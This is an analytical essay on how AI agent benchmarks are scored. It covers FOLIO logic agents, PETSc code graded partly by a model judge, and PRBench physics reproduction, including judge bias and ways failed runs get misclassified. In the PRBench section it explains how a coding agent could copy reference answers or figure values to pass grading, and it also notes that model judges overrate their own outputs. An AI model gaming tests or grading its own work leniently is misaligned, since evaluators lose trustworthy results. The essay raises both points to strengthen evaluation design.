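Both agents score 70 per cent. Agent A usually answers and is often wrong, so its developer has to improve its reasoning. Agent B gives a label in 76 cases and is right in 70 of them, or 92 per cent. Its developer should first fix the output format, which might recover several points in an afternoon, and then try a longer time limit. Agent B wouldn't necessarily reach 92 per cent overall, because the problems it ran out of time on may also be the hardest.

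Real agents differ in this way too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which analysed results from the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, found that the weakest agents mostly ran out of time instead of finishing with a wrong answer. It still graded whatever they had left behind, and 11.8 per cent of the graded timeouts passed. A half-finished logic problem leaves nothing comparable to grade. The analysis excluded the roughly 27 per cent of trials that had crashes or other faults in the testing equipment, because counting them as wrong answers would have penalised agents for faults that weren't theirs. RUNTIMEERROR carries the same risk unless the record shows which program crashed.

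The code that assigns these failure types can also make mistakes. *Mingbird* (2026) compares agent harnesses. One harness lost eight runs to dropped connections, and its software recorded all eight as completed. Another used no tools in 21 of its 72 runs. A benchmark that checks only the final output gives these runs the same zero as a serious attempt that failed.

Ni, Xiao and Liang concede that a traditional benchmark can also handle timeouts and similar problems. *DAR* (2026), a study of agents that reason about rules and obligations, does so with ordinary harnesses, and reports timeouts, crashes and unreadable answers separately for each one. The Berkeley paper gives no such counts for its two agents, only their accuracy on each label, so readers can't tell how many of the missed problems were failures of logic.

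### Step-by-step reasoning against solver code

Both agents in the study use the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the temperature at zero and no worked examples. One reasons step by step in English. The other translates the problem into a program for Z3, a solver that can determine whether a set of logical statements is satisfiable, meaning that all of them can be true at once. If the premises are $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ and the conclusion is $\psi$, the labels follow from two checks:

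$$\text{TRUE:}\quad \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_n \wedge \neg\psi \ \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

$$\text{FALSE:}\quad \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_n \wedge \psi \ \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

If both sets are satisfiable, the answer is UNCERTAIN. For the turkey problem, the solver looks for a situation in which all the premises hold and Tom is not an Ocellated turkey. It finds none, so the conclusion is TRUE. The program has sixty seconds to run. If it crashes, the agent can use the error message to correct the code, with up to three attempts.

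On FOLIO's validation set of 203 examples, the agents scored as follows:

| Reference label | Step by step | Solver code |
|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 65 of 73 (89.04%) | 66 of 73 (90.41%) |
| FALSE | 27 of 61 (44.26%) | 47 of 61 (77.05%) |
| UNCERTAIN | 58 of 69 (84.06%) | 63 of 69 (91.30%) |
| All | 150 of 203 (73.89%) | 176 of 203 (86.70%) |

The solver agent answered 26 more problems correctly, and FALSE problems account for 20 of that lead. Luck is an unlikely explanation, even on the assumption most favourable to it, that the agents never missed the same problem. The solver agent would then have won 53 of the 80 problems on which they differed and lost 27. If each of those 80 results were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 200 tries. The true odds are somewhat less extreme because several conclusions share the same premises and the results are therefore not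 fully independent.

The solver reasons correctly about whatever program it receives, but a bad translation can still produce a wrong answer. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer Claude models on FOLIO and a second logic benchmark. Of the 1,088 translations that led to a wrong answer, 957 ran without error. Correcting only the programs that crashed barely changed accuracy. The Berkeley agent's three repair attempts probably helped little for the same reason, and most of its bad translations would appear in the records as ordinary wrong labels.

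A bad translation can also earn a point. Suppose the program leaves out the premise that Tom is not an Osceola turkey. The solver then finds that Tom could be one and answers UNCERTAIN to the question about the Ocellated type, which the evaluator marks wrong. But the same program also gives UNCERTAIN for Joey, which the evaluator marks right. Because the evaluator compares only labels, it can't detect that this correct answer came from a faulty translation, so the 91.30 per cent on UNCERTAIN problems may be slightly too high.

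### How the team cleaned the reference labels

*LINC* (2023), an earlier study of language models combined with logic software, found errors in 22 of 204 FOLIO validation examples and removed those examples before testing. In eight of the 22, the formulas implied a different label from the one supplied.

Ni, Xiao and Liang tried to repair the faulty examples instead. They ran FOLIO's own formulas through Vampire, a theorem prover, which first checked that the premises were consistent, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion and its opposite. Vampire then made the same two checks as the solver agent and compared the resulting label with the expected one. If they differed, a critique agent looked for translation errors, such as a missing bracket or two spellings of one name, and a refiner agent corrected the formulas. Both agents were language models. The cycle repeated until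 Vampire produced the expected label. If the attempts ran out first, the team flagged the example for manual review.

Vampire confirmed 154 of the 203 labels straight away and 10 more after repairs. The remaining 39, or 19.2 per cent, stayed unresolved. All 203 counted towards the agents' scores.

Agreement after a repair is weak evidence that the label was right. If an annotator had mistakenly marked the conclusion about Joey as TRUE, Vampire would correctly answer UNCERTAIN, and the critique agent would look for a fault in the formulas. It might decide that "Joey" is an inconsistent name for Tom. The refiner would then change the name, making a correct formula wrong. Vampire would answer TRUE, and the cycle would stop with the wrong label accepted.

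The effect of such a search can be put into numbers. Let $a$ be the probability that the cycle reaches the expected label when that label is right, and $b$ the probability when it is wrong. Then

$$\text{odds after agreement} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{a}{b}.$$

An independent check keeps $b$ close to zero, but each extra repair attempt raises it, which makes agreement weaker evidence that the label is right. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of finding a faulty formula that fits a wrong label, five attempts give $b = 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$. With $a = 0.8$, agreement then only about doubles the odds that the label is right.

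This problem directly affects only the 10 repaired examples. The 154 that passed without repair are more reliable, but their formulas and labels aren't independent either. FOLIO's annotators wrote both, and Han and colleagues had already used logic software to check that they matched. An annotator who misreads a sentence can get both wrong in the same way. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a probable case from FOLIO's training set, in which a mistranslated premise may have caused the wrong label.

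### How far the labels could change the result

An independent check has to start from the English sentences. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports one from the University of Udine. Two reviewers trained in logic each read half of the validation set, then checked the other's half. They found errors in the formulas of 42.5 per cent of the entries, where an entry is either a full set of premises or a single conclusion, and corrected 17 labels, 8.4 per cent of the total. Because bad formulas were much more common than bad labels, most of Berkeley's 39 unresolved examples probably have a correct label and a faulty translation.

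The Berkeley team found far fewer wrong labels. A later version of the study, *Agentified Benchmarking for Logical Reasoning Agents*, describes the labels as fully reviewed, and only three differ from the originals. Part of the disagreement with Udine may come from ambiguous English, which Brunello and colleagues found in 17.8 per cent of entries. For example, given the premises "Every volunteer is either a cook or a driver" and "Ana is a volunteer and a cook", the statement "Ana is a driver" is FALSE if "either … or" rules out being both, and UNCERTAIN if it doesn't. The Udine reviewers always chose the first reading, but a tested agent that chooses the second has made no error in logic.

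These doubts matter because 39 examples were unresolved, more than the solver agent's lead of 26 answers. In the worst case, the solver agent was right and its rival wrong on all 39, and leaving them out would put it 13 behind, but this is extremely unlikely. If the lead is spread evenly over the 203 examples, the solver agent is still 21 ahead without the 39.

The FALSE problems deserve the closest look because they supply most of the lead. Berkeley counts 61 of them, while the Udine version, which Vaccarino and colleagues used, has 54 among 202 examples. Even if the one missing example was FALSE, at least six others have a different label in the Udine version. Correcting a label can change the lead by at most two answers, if one agent loses a point and the other gains one. Six corrections could therefore cut the lead to 14. All 17 Udine corrections could reverse it, but only if nearly every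 one favoured the step-by-step agent. The solver agent is very probably better, though the margin of 12.8 percentage points is less certain.

The evaluator in this test consists of a loop, a parser and a comparison, so it doesn't need to be a model that acts over several steps. It is called an agent because it exchanges tasks and results through A2A, so developers don't need a separate adapter for each benchmark. An ordinary script with the same labels and time limits would produce the same scores, including any errors that come from the labels.

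The later version of the study scored the agents' saved answers against two sets of labels. The agents scored 175 and 146 with the reviewed labels, and 174 and 145 with FOLIO's original labels, so the lead was 29 either way. Rescoring the same answers with the Udine labels would show how much of that lead depends on the disputed examples.

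## PETSc code: combining program checks with a model's judgement

A script can grade a logic problem by comparing two labels because the problem has one right answer, but scientific software can be written in many acceptable ways, and a specialist may object to some programs that give the right answer. *An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* presents petscagent-bench, a benchmark from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that tests whether agents use PETSc as an expert would. PETSc is a numerical library with more than 6,000 functions for solving equations on parallel computers. The benchmark's evaluator, which came third in the coding track of the AgentBeats competition, compiles and runs each program, then has a language model judge qualities that can't be checked by running it, such as readability.

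### Code that works but is out of date

PETSc functions return an error code, which the calling program should check. C programmers used to do this with a macro, a short name that the compiler replaces with longer code:

`ierr = VecSet(x, 1.0); CHKERRQ(ierr);`

In 2022, version 3.17 of the library introduced a shorter form:

`PetscCall(VecSet(x, 1.0));`

The old macro is now deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it, but it behaves identically to the new one, according to its manual page (PETSc's *CHKERRQ*). The compiler also accepts it without warning, according to the release notes (PETSc's *Changes*). In a message to the developers' mailing list, *CHKERRQ vs PetscCall for Fortran?*, Knepley (2022) explained that the macro was kept because removing it "needlessly breaks code".

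The Argonne team found that leading models often write programs that compile, run and produce the correct answer but still use the `CHKERRQ` macro. No test of the output can detect this. The team blames outdated training data, which is plausible because the macro's manual page still lists a PETSc tutorial program as an example of its use.

A macro that has no effect on the result can still make the program harder to maintain alongside newer code, and petscagent-bench counts such conventions as part of expertise. That is a choice about what to grade, and a user who needs one answer quickly might reasonably choose differently.

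The macro is also a weak reason to use a model as the grader, because a text search finds it instantly. A model is more useful for judging questions such as whether the chosen solver suits the equations, which can't be answered by searching the code for a single word.

### From the compiler to the model judge

The evaluator loads a problem from a file and sends its description to the tested agent through A2A. The agent returns its source files with instructions for running them. The evaluator passes these to an MCP server with two tools. One compiles the files against an installed copy of PETSc, and the other runs the program on a chosen number of parallel processes and returns the output, any errors and the exit code. All of this happens in a sandbox, so a faulty program can't damage the evaluator.

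The evaluator then applies 14 checks in three stages:

| Stage | Scoring category | Checks by a program | Checks by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Correctness | Compilation, execution, memory safety | |
| Gates | Library-specific | Use of PETSc's interface | |
| Metrics | Correctness | Numerical accuracy | |
| Metrics | Performance | Execution time | |
| Quality | Code | | Readability, style, documentation |
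| Quality | Appropriateness | | Choice of algorithm, choice of solver |
| Quality | Library-specific | Error handling, parallel awareness | Best practices |

To pass the gates, a program must compile, run to the end without crashing, use memory safely and follow PETSc's basic pattern, for example by starting the library before using it and closing it afterwards. If it fails any gate, the evaluation stops with a score of zero. This saves money because the evaluator pays for model calls only for code that passes every gate.

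Numerical accuracy depends on the relative error $\varepsilon$, the size of the difference between the program's output and the reference values, divided by the size of the reference values:

$$s_{\mathrm{acc}} = \min\left(1,\, e^{-\varepsilon/\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = 10^{-3} \text{ by default}.$$

An error of 0.01 per cent gives a score of 0.90, an error of 0.1 per cent gives 0.37, and an error of 1 per cent gives almost zero. This strictness suits a problem that specifies the method and the grid in detail. If a problem leaves them open, two correct programs can differ by more than 0.1 per cent because one uses a coarser grid, and the benchmark's author then needs to set a larger $\tau$.

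A program gets the full speed score if it finishes within half a second. The score falls to 0.8 at one second, 0.6 at two and 0.2 at four, decreasing linearly between these points. The thresholds apply to one fixed machine, and the team doesn't claim that they show how well a program would scale to a supercomputer.

Accuracy is a metric and not a gate, so a program that runs quickly but prints the wrong numbers can still score up to 65 points out of 100, while one with a missing semicolon scores zero. The team therefore reports the category scores beside the total, and anyone who needs correct results should read the correctness score first.

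### Scoring one submission

Within each category, the evaluator averages the scores $s_i$ of the single checks, weighting each by a confidence value $a_i$. It then rescales the category scores to 0–100 and combines them with fixed weights:

$$S_{\text{category}} = \frac{a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots}{a_1 + a_2 + \dots}, \qquad S = 0.35\,S_{\text{corr}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{perf}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{code}} + 0.20\,S_{\text{lib}} + 0.15\,S_{\text{appr}}.$$

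The formula doesn't specify whether a passed gate also counts as a score of 1 in the average. The team's reported correctness averages, from 33 to 76, suggest that it doesn't, so the invented example below treats the gates only as filters.

An agent submits a program that passes all four gates, has a relative error of 0.02 per cent and takes 1.5 seconds. Its accuracy score is $e^{-0.2} = 0.82$ and its speed score is 0.70. Because it uses `CHKERRQ`, the error-handling check gives it only 0.2. It gets full marks for parallel awareness, a check whose confidence the team fixed at 0.8. The model judge gives the program 0.5 for best practices and higher scores for its other five checks, always with a confidence of 0.9. The library-specific score is then

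$$S_{\text{lib}} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 1.0}{0.9 + 1.0 + 0.8} = 0.537.$$

| Category | Scores of the single checks | Category score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Accuracy 0.82 | 81.9 | 0.35 | 28.7 |
| Performance | Time 0.70 | 70.0 | 0.15 | 10.5 |
| Code | Readability 0.9, style 0.8, documentation 0.7 | 80.0 | 0.15 | 12.0 |
| Library-specific | Best practices 0.5, error handling 0.2, parallel awareness 1.0 | 53.7 | 0.20 | 10.7 |
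| Appropriateness | Algorithm 0.9, solver 0.7 | 80.0 | 0.15 | 12.0 |
| Total | | | | 73.9 |

The old macro costs this program 5.9 points, the amount it would gain if its error-handling score rose to 1.

The total would drop to 46.6 if the judge model gave zero on all six of its checks, and rise to 83.2 if it gave full marks. The model therefore controls at most 36.7 points: 15 for code, 15 for appropriateness and 6.7 for best practices. In practice it controls somewhat less, because the evaluator supports three of the six checks with code analysis or simple rules. Scoring every check 0.1 higher adds 3.7 points.

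### Weighting scores by the judge's own confidence

The team sets the confidence values for the program-run checks in advance. The memory check, for instance, has a confidence of 1.0 with the analysis tool Valgrind and 0.7 without it. For the six checks run by a model, the judge model outputs a confidence value, which the evaluator uses unchanged.

In the code and appropriateness categories, the model does all the checks, so only the ratios between its confidence values affect the score. If it reports 0.2 for readability, style and documentation, the 0.2 cancels out and the category score is the same as if it had reported 0.9 for all three. The model's judgements therefore determine all 30 points in these two categories, even if it is guessing on every check.

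Unequal confidence values can change a score even when no verdict changes. Suppose the judge in the example gives the documentation 0.3 instead of 0.7. With equal confidence, the code category falls to 66.7. If the judge also lowers its confidence in that one verdict to 0.3, the category rises to 77.1 and the total gains 1.6 points. That is reasonable if the judge tends to be less confident in the verdicts it gets wrong.

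In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade students' science answers and compared three ways of estimating how likely each grade was to be right. Asking the model for its confidence worked better than taking a vote among five repeated gradings or using the probability the model assigned to its verdict. But the reported confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points, and it was only slightly higher for right grades than for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong grade, the right one had the higher confidence roughly 57 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset and the size of the models, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

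In the same study, 86 per cent of the confidence values were above 0.8, counting both the models' own reports and the verdict probabilities. If the PETSc judge behaves similarly, most of its weights lie between 0.8 and 1.0, and the largest of these is at most 1.25 times the smallest. A plain average would then give nearly the same score and be easier to explain. The study's figures come from smaller models giving yes-or-no grades on schoolwork and university chemistry, so they may not apply to a stronger model reading C code. But the literature review in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) also lists overconfidence among the known faults of model judges.

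An earlier version of the Argonne paper listed confidence weighting as one of the measures that reduce the judge's variation between runs. It isn't obvious why weighting would help, since the confidence values come from the same model and can vary too. The team could easily test this by recalculating its saved results with equal weights.

### Results for three models

The benchmark has six problems, covering tasks such as simulating a system over time, solving linear equations on a mesh, optimisation and distributing data among processors. Where a problem resembled a PETSc tutorial, the team altered it so that a memorised solution would fail. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 (all since overtaken by newer models) each tried every problem three times, making 54 attempts in total.

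GPT-5.2 averaged 32.6 points, and the other two averaged 39.0 and 38.9. Of the 54 attempts, 25 scored zero at the gates.

If these averages include the zeros, the 29 programs that passed the gates averaged about 69, so the averages mostly reflect how often programs passed rather than mediocre code. On the same assumption, one more success adds about $69/18 = 3.8$ points to a model's average, so the 6.4 points between the highest and lowest model amount to fewer than two programs. That gap is too small to be a basis for choosing a model, and the 0.1-point difference between the top two is meaningless.

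In the earlier version of the paper, compilation errors caused most of the gate failures. The team concluded that agents could pass much more often if they were able to compile their code, read the error messages and try again. Everyday coding agents already work this way, so the scores probably understate what the same models could do with a compiler. The deeper failures the team describes would be harder to fix. For example, a program whose tolerances don't suit the equations still compiles.

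### The same programs under two judges

GPT-5.2 was both the judge and one of the three models under test. To find out how much this mattered, the team had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judge the same saved programs, so any difference in the scores came from the judges. Over 12 attempts, the totals differed by 1.1 points on average and by 4.5 at most.

Both numbers are small compared with the 36.7 points that depend on the judge. An average difference of 1.1 would result if one judge scored every check 0.03 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. But as with the repackaged coding benchmarks, similar totals can hide disagreements that cancel out, and only comparing the scores check by check would reveal them.

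The tested agent's variation between runs had a much larger effect. In the run that the team used for the swap, GPT-5.2 scored 56.4 points, the highest of the three models, but it scored lowest over three runs. A tester with a limited budget would learn more from repeating the problems than from paying for a second judge.

The largest gap was 4.5 points, when GPT-5.2 scored one of its own programs higher than Claude did. One program proves little, but model judges do tend to favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) showed this for code in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked 12 models whether each program in a set would pass particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real test results. GPT-5 was right 97 per cent of the time. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass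 if it had written the program itself as it was if an unrelated model had written it.

Some of this may be repeated misunderstanding rather than favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes the code may well misunderstand it again when it reads the code, and miss the error. The score is too high in either case. The ratio is also so high partly because GPT-5 made so few mistakes about other models' code. For two Claude models in the same test, the ratio was between 1.7 and 1.8.

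petscagent-bench compiles each program and compares its answer with reference values, so the judge can't pass a program that fails either check. Self-preference can affect only the six checks that rely on the model's judgement. For these, the study's results on medical conversations are a closer comparison, since the criteria there included subjective ones such as tone. In that test, GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points out of 100, measured against a panel of judges.

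GPT-5.2 could still have this bias even though it came last. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that a Qwen model whose medical answers came first in fewer than one per cent of judgements still ranked those answers higher than outside judges did. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so anonymous submissions would do little to prevent it. The bias can't explain why GPT-5.2 came last, because if the judge scored its own model too high, a correction would lower that model's score further.

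The team addresses this worry with the swap test, which makes a large distortion unlikely. They also advise readers to treat the judge's scores as "structured expert-assistance signals, not ground truth", and to compare totals only between agents that the same evaluator graded with the same settings.

Measuring the bias properly would require separating self-preference from general leniency. Suppose GPT-5.2 scores its own programs three points higher than Claude scores them, and Gemini's programs one point higher. One of the three points is then general leniency, and the other two suggest self-preference. Claude's programs can't serve as the neutral comparison because Claude may favour them. With only 12 programs in all, the estimate would be rough, and it would be simpler to use a judge from a company with no model in the test.

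### Agreement between models and agreement with experts

Two judges that agree may both be wrong, and this is much more likely if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this tendency in three newer judges from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each judge picked the better of two responses and was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors.

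To see what this does to the value of a second opinion, take two judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time, so $p = 0.08$. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in $0.08^2 = 0.64$ per cent of cases. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.56$, the figure is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p) = 0.0064 + 0.56 \times 0.0736 \approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8 per cent, more than seven times as often. Whenever one judge is wrong, the other makes the same mistake about 60 per cent of the time. Hossain and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of judges, $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$, which for these two comes to 1.3.

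Smaller open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), but they were also wrong much more often. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading judges raised majority-vote accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent that GPT, Claude and Grok reached by themselves.

Rubric grading shows a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges of two different kinds agreed with each other more than with the reference labels.

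Thin or outdated knowledge of PETSc is a likely source of errors shared between judges. In *AI Assistants to Enhance and Exploit the PETSc Knowledge Base*, Smith, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT in January 2025 what "KSPBurb" does. No such solver exists, although the name follows the pattern of PETSc's solvers, and ChatGPT described it in confident technical detail. Later versions recognised the trick. A judge with a similar gap may approve an unsuitable solver because it sounds right, and a second judge trained on much the same documents may give the same score, even though PETSc developers would reject it.

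The Argonne team calls a comparison with independent PETSc experts an important next step but has not yet made one. Several of its members already have a method from the ChatGPT study, in which reviewers scored answers to 37 questions from 0 ("nonsensical") to 4 (close to an expert's own answer) without knowing which system had produced them. The 29 programs that passed the gates would be few enough for a similar blind review. At least two developers should score each program separately, because experts may disagree about style, and we can hardly expect a model to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

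The choice of reviewers also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with those of two human panels. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with three experts and at most 0.07 with five crowdworkers. General C programmers could probably assess how readable a PETSc program is, but only people who know the library could say whether its solver was a sensible choice.

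## PRBench: dispatching, polling and grading physics reproductions

In the PETSc benchmark, the judge model awards at most 36.7 of the 100 points, and ordinary programs award the rest. In PRBench, which physicists at Peking University published in March 2026, a model awards all 100. In each task, an agent must read a published physics paper, write the simulation it describes and reproduce its numbers. An evaluator agent sends out the task, checks on progress for up to six hours and then starts the grading. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) documents all of these steps, which makes it a good example of the green-and-white pattern.

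### How physicists built the tasks

PRBench has 30 tasks from 11 subfields, including quantum optics, nuclear physics and plasma physics. More than 20 research groups chose the papers. Each paper's main results had to come from a simulation or another substantial computation, usually with five to ten figures or tables to check. The paper also had to describe its method in enough detail for someone to repeat it, and the computation had to finish within a few hours.

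Experts then reproduced each paper. Their code and output became the ground truth, and another expert checked both against the publication. This is good evidence that the tasks are possible, at least for a physicist who knows the field and can fill in details the paper omits.

The tested agent receives the paper and an instruction that lists the required output. The evaluator also has the experts' code, their data and a rubric that sets the tolerance for each task. Monte Carlo simulations get a looser tolerance than calculations with a fixed answer, because they use random numbers and their results vary between runs.

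Agents return their results as CSV files (plain-text tables) instead of plots, so the grader can compare numbers directly. The team chose this format because models often misread the scale of an axis or the position of a point when reading plots.

### One run from start to finish

A run goes through eight steps:

1. The framework reserves two network ports and starts the evaluator and the tested agent as separate A2A servers.
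2. It creates a new container with 2 to 8 gigabytes of memory and copies in the instruction, the paper with its images and any input files.
3. The evaluator sends the task to the tested agent.
4. The tested agent starts a coding tool, such as OpenAI's Codex, inside the container. The tool reads the paper, writes the code and runs the simulation.
5. The evaluator polls the tested agent until it reports that it has finished.
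6. The framework copies the experts' data and code into a protected directory in the container.
7. A model grades the work in the same container and writes a structured report.
8. The framework exports the logs and intermediate files, ends all processes and deletes the container.

Ordinary code can do everything except steps 4 and 7. The framework starts both servers itself, and the tested agent is a wrapper around a coding tool that the framework installs. A2A therefore connects two programs from the same team, which a conventional harness could do just as well. PRBench shows that the pattern can handle long scientific jobs, but it doesn't test whether another team's agent could join without extra work.

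The delay before step 6 keeps the reference data out of the container while the agent works. Coding agents routinely search their surroundings for useful files, so if the data were there from the start, an agent could find them with a single command and copy them, perhaps without recognising them as the answers.

Grading in the same container leaves a smaller risk. The framework ends all processes only in step 8, so a background program that the agent started could still be running when the answers arrive, and only the directory's protection would stop it from reading them. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark for original physics research, avoids this by copying the finished work into a second container for grading.

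The delay also can't hide results that are already in the paper. An agent could estimate values from a curve in a published figure and write them into its CSV file. The experts' reference data sometimes have a higher resolution than the original figures, so such estimates may fail a strict tolerance but would probably pass a loose one.

### What polling can and cannot detect

PRBench's time limits range from 800 seconds (about 13 minutes) to 21,600 seconds (six hours). The paper doesn't give the polling interval, but if the evaluator polled once a minute, it would poll at most 13 times within the shortest limit and 360 times within the longest.

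The resulting delay of up to a minute is usually harmless, since PRBench doesn't score speed, but it can change the result when an agent finishes close to the time limit. For example, an agent might finish a task in 790 seconds when the limit is 800. The evaluator polls at 780 seconds, when the agent is still working, and again at 840, after the limit has passed. If it uses its own clock to check the limit, it wrongly records a timeout. An extra poll at exactly 800 seconds would prevent this.

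Longer tasks have a harder problem, because a reply of WORKING, the A2A state for a task in progress, can mean several things. Imagine four runs of a six-hour task, each two hours old:

| Run | What has happened | Reported state | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | The simulation is running normally and needs three more hours | WORKING | It finishes after five hours |
| Stalled | The coding tool is waiting for a reply from its language model that will never come | WORKING | It reaches the time limit |
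| Crashed | The simulation used up the memory and the coding tool died with it | WORKING | It reaches the time limit |
| Falsely complete | The scripts ended without an error but wrote no data | COMPLETED | The grader receives empty files |

The crashed run can still report WORKING because the A2A server and the coding tool are separate programs. The server may keep answering after the tool has crashed, unless its developer made it check that the tool is still running. Four hours later, the stalled run and the crashed run both end as timeouts, and their records look the same as those of a simulation that was too slow.

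Qiu and colleagues encountered several of these problems. Some agents chose methods that converged too slowly for the time limit. Others ran out of memory because they stored huge tables that were almost all zeros. In an electrodynamics task, Codex wrote scripts that finished without an error but produced no output.

More evidence from inside the container would help, although each signal has a weakness. The coding tool's exit code shows a crash at once. Processor use usually separates a slow simulation from a stalled one, but a program stuck in an endless loop also keeps the processor busy. A file's last modification time is even less reliable, since many simulations write their results only at the end. An evaluator that stopped every run after thirty minutes without a new file would end the slow but working run in the table.

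It is safer to let every run use its full time and record these signals to help the tester decide later which runs to repeat. You, Ke and colleagues sensibly base that decision on what caused the run to end. They keep the result if the model was the cause, for example because it reached the time limit or ran out of memory. They repeat the test if the cause was the infrastructure, such as a lost container or an error at the model's provider. In the table, only the stalled run would be repeated, and a tester who knew only that it had timed out couldn't tell it from the crashed one.

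The run that was falsely reported as complete doesn't need to be repeated. A short script could check that each required file exists and contains numbers. An empty result should then count against the agent, because checking its own output is part of the task.

PRBench's treatment of failed runs is less clear. Its scores are averages over "tasks with available results", and the paper doesn't specify how many results were missing or why. If an agent averaged 34 points on 27 tasks and its other three runs crashed, counting the crashes as zero would lower its average to 30.6. Agents with different missing tasks would also have taken slightly different tests. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a later reproduction benchmark, counts every missing outcome as zero. This penalizes agents for failures they didn't cause, but it compares all agents on the same tasks.

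### How four parts make up the score

The grader scores each run on four parts: whether the agent understood the method ($M$), whether its code carries out that method correctly ($C$), how closely its data match the reference ($D$), and whether it delivered all the required files ($F$). The overall score is

$$S = 0.05M + 0.30C + 0.60D + 0.05F.$$

The best agent, Codex with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, averaged 78, 43, 21 and 92 on the four parts:

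$$0.05 \times 78 + 0.30 \times 43 + 0.60 \times 21 + 0.05 \times 92 = 3.9 + 12.9 + 12.6 + 4.6 = 34.0.$$

A quarter of these points (8.5 out of 34) came from describing the method and delivering the files, which together carry only a tenth of the weight. For DeepSeek V3.2, a weaker agent, the share was 40 per cent. The data score of 21 is therefore a better guide than the total of 34 to how well the agent reproduces physics results.

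The heavy weight on data also makes the total sensitive to how the grader judges them. If the grader scores an agent's data 10 points too low, the total drops by 6 points. The same error lowers the total by 3 points if it is made on code, and by half a point on either of the other parts.

The data score leaves room for such errors. A script could calculate the distance between two columns of numbers, as the PETSc benchmark does, but PRBench's grader also considers whether a curve has the right scale, the right trend and plausible physical behaviour. This flexibility is useful when an agent has calculated a correct curve at different points from the experts. However, the model still has to decide, guided by the rubric, how much credit to give a curve that has the right shape and is 20 per cent too high.

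The effect on the ranking depends on the kind of error. If the grader is 10 points too strict with everyone, all totals fall by 6 and the order stays the same. Random errors mostly cancel out, because each agent takes 30 tasks three times. If the error in each data score has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors are independent, the error in the agent's total has a standard deviation of only

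$$0.6 \times \frac{10}{\sqrt{90}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points.}$$

If the grader instead makes the same mistake in all three runs of a task, perhaps because it misreads the rubric, the figure rises to about 1.1. A bias that affects one agent more than another is more serious, because repeating the runs doesn't reduce it.

### The rule that every part must exceed 0.9

PRBench also reports an "end-to-end callback rate", the share of tasks that an agent reproduces completely. A run succeeds only if each of the four parts scores above 0.9. This stops an agent from offsetting wrong data with a good description of the method, but small differences in score can decide the result. For example, a run that scores 0.91 on every part succeeds with a total of 0.91, while a run that scores 0.88 for its description of the method and 1 for everything else fails with a total of 0.994.

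Small grading errors matter much more here than they do for the average. Suppose that a run deserves 93 on all four parts, and that the grader's error on each part follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The run has an 84 per cent chance of scoring above 90 on any one part. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all four is

$$0.84^4 \approx 0.50.$$

The grader would reject half of such runs, even though they all deserve to pass. It would also wrongly pass about a quarter of runs that deserve 88 on one part and 100 on the others.

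### Results from March 2026

Qiu and colleagues tested six combinations of harness and model, with these average scores:

| Agent | Method | Code | Data | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 | 92.0 | 34.0 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.0 | 36.0 | 16.0 | 90.0 | 28.5 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 61.9 | 22.0 | 11.4 | 80.6 | 20.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.2 | 19.3 | 8.9 | 84.2 | 18.5 |
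| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 55.6 | 16.3 | 10.0 | 86.0 | 18.0 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 50.5 | 18.8 | 10.6 | 67.0 | 17.9 |

None of the six reproduced a single paper completely.

The first two rows have the same model, so the 5.5 points between them come from the harness or from chance. The last four agents are within 2.7 points of each other. Grading one agent's data 4.5 points more strictly than another's would close that gap, so their order means little. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead over the other models is much more reliable, although only the OpenCode row allows a comparison within one harness.

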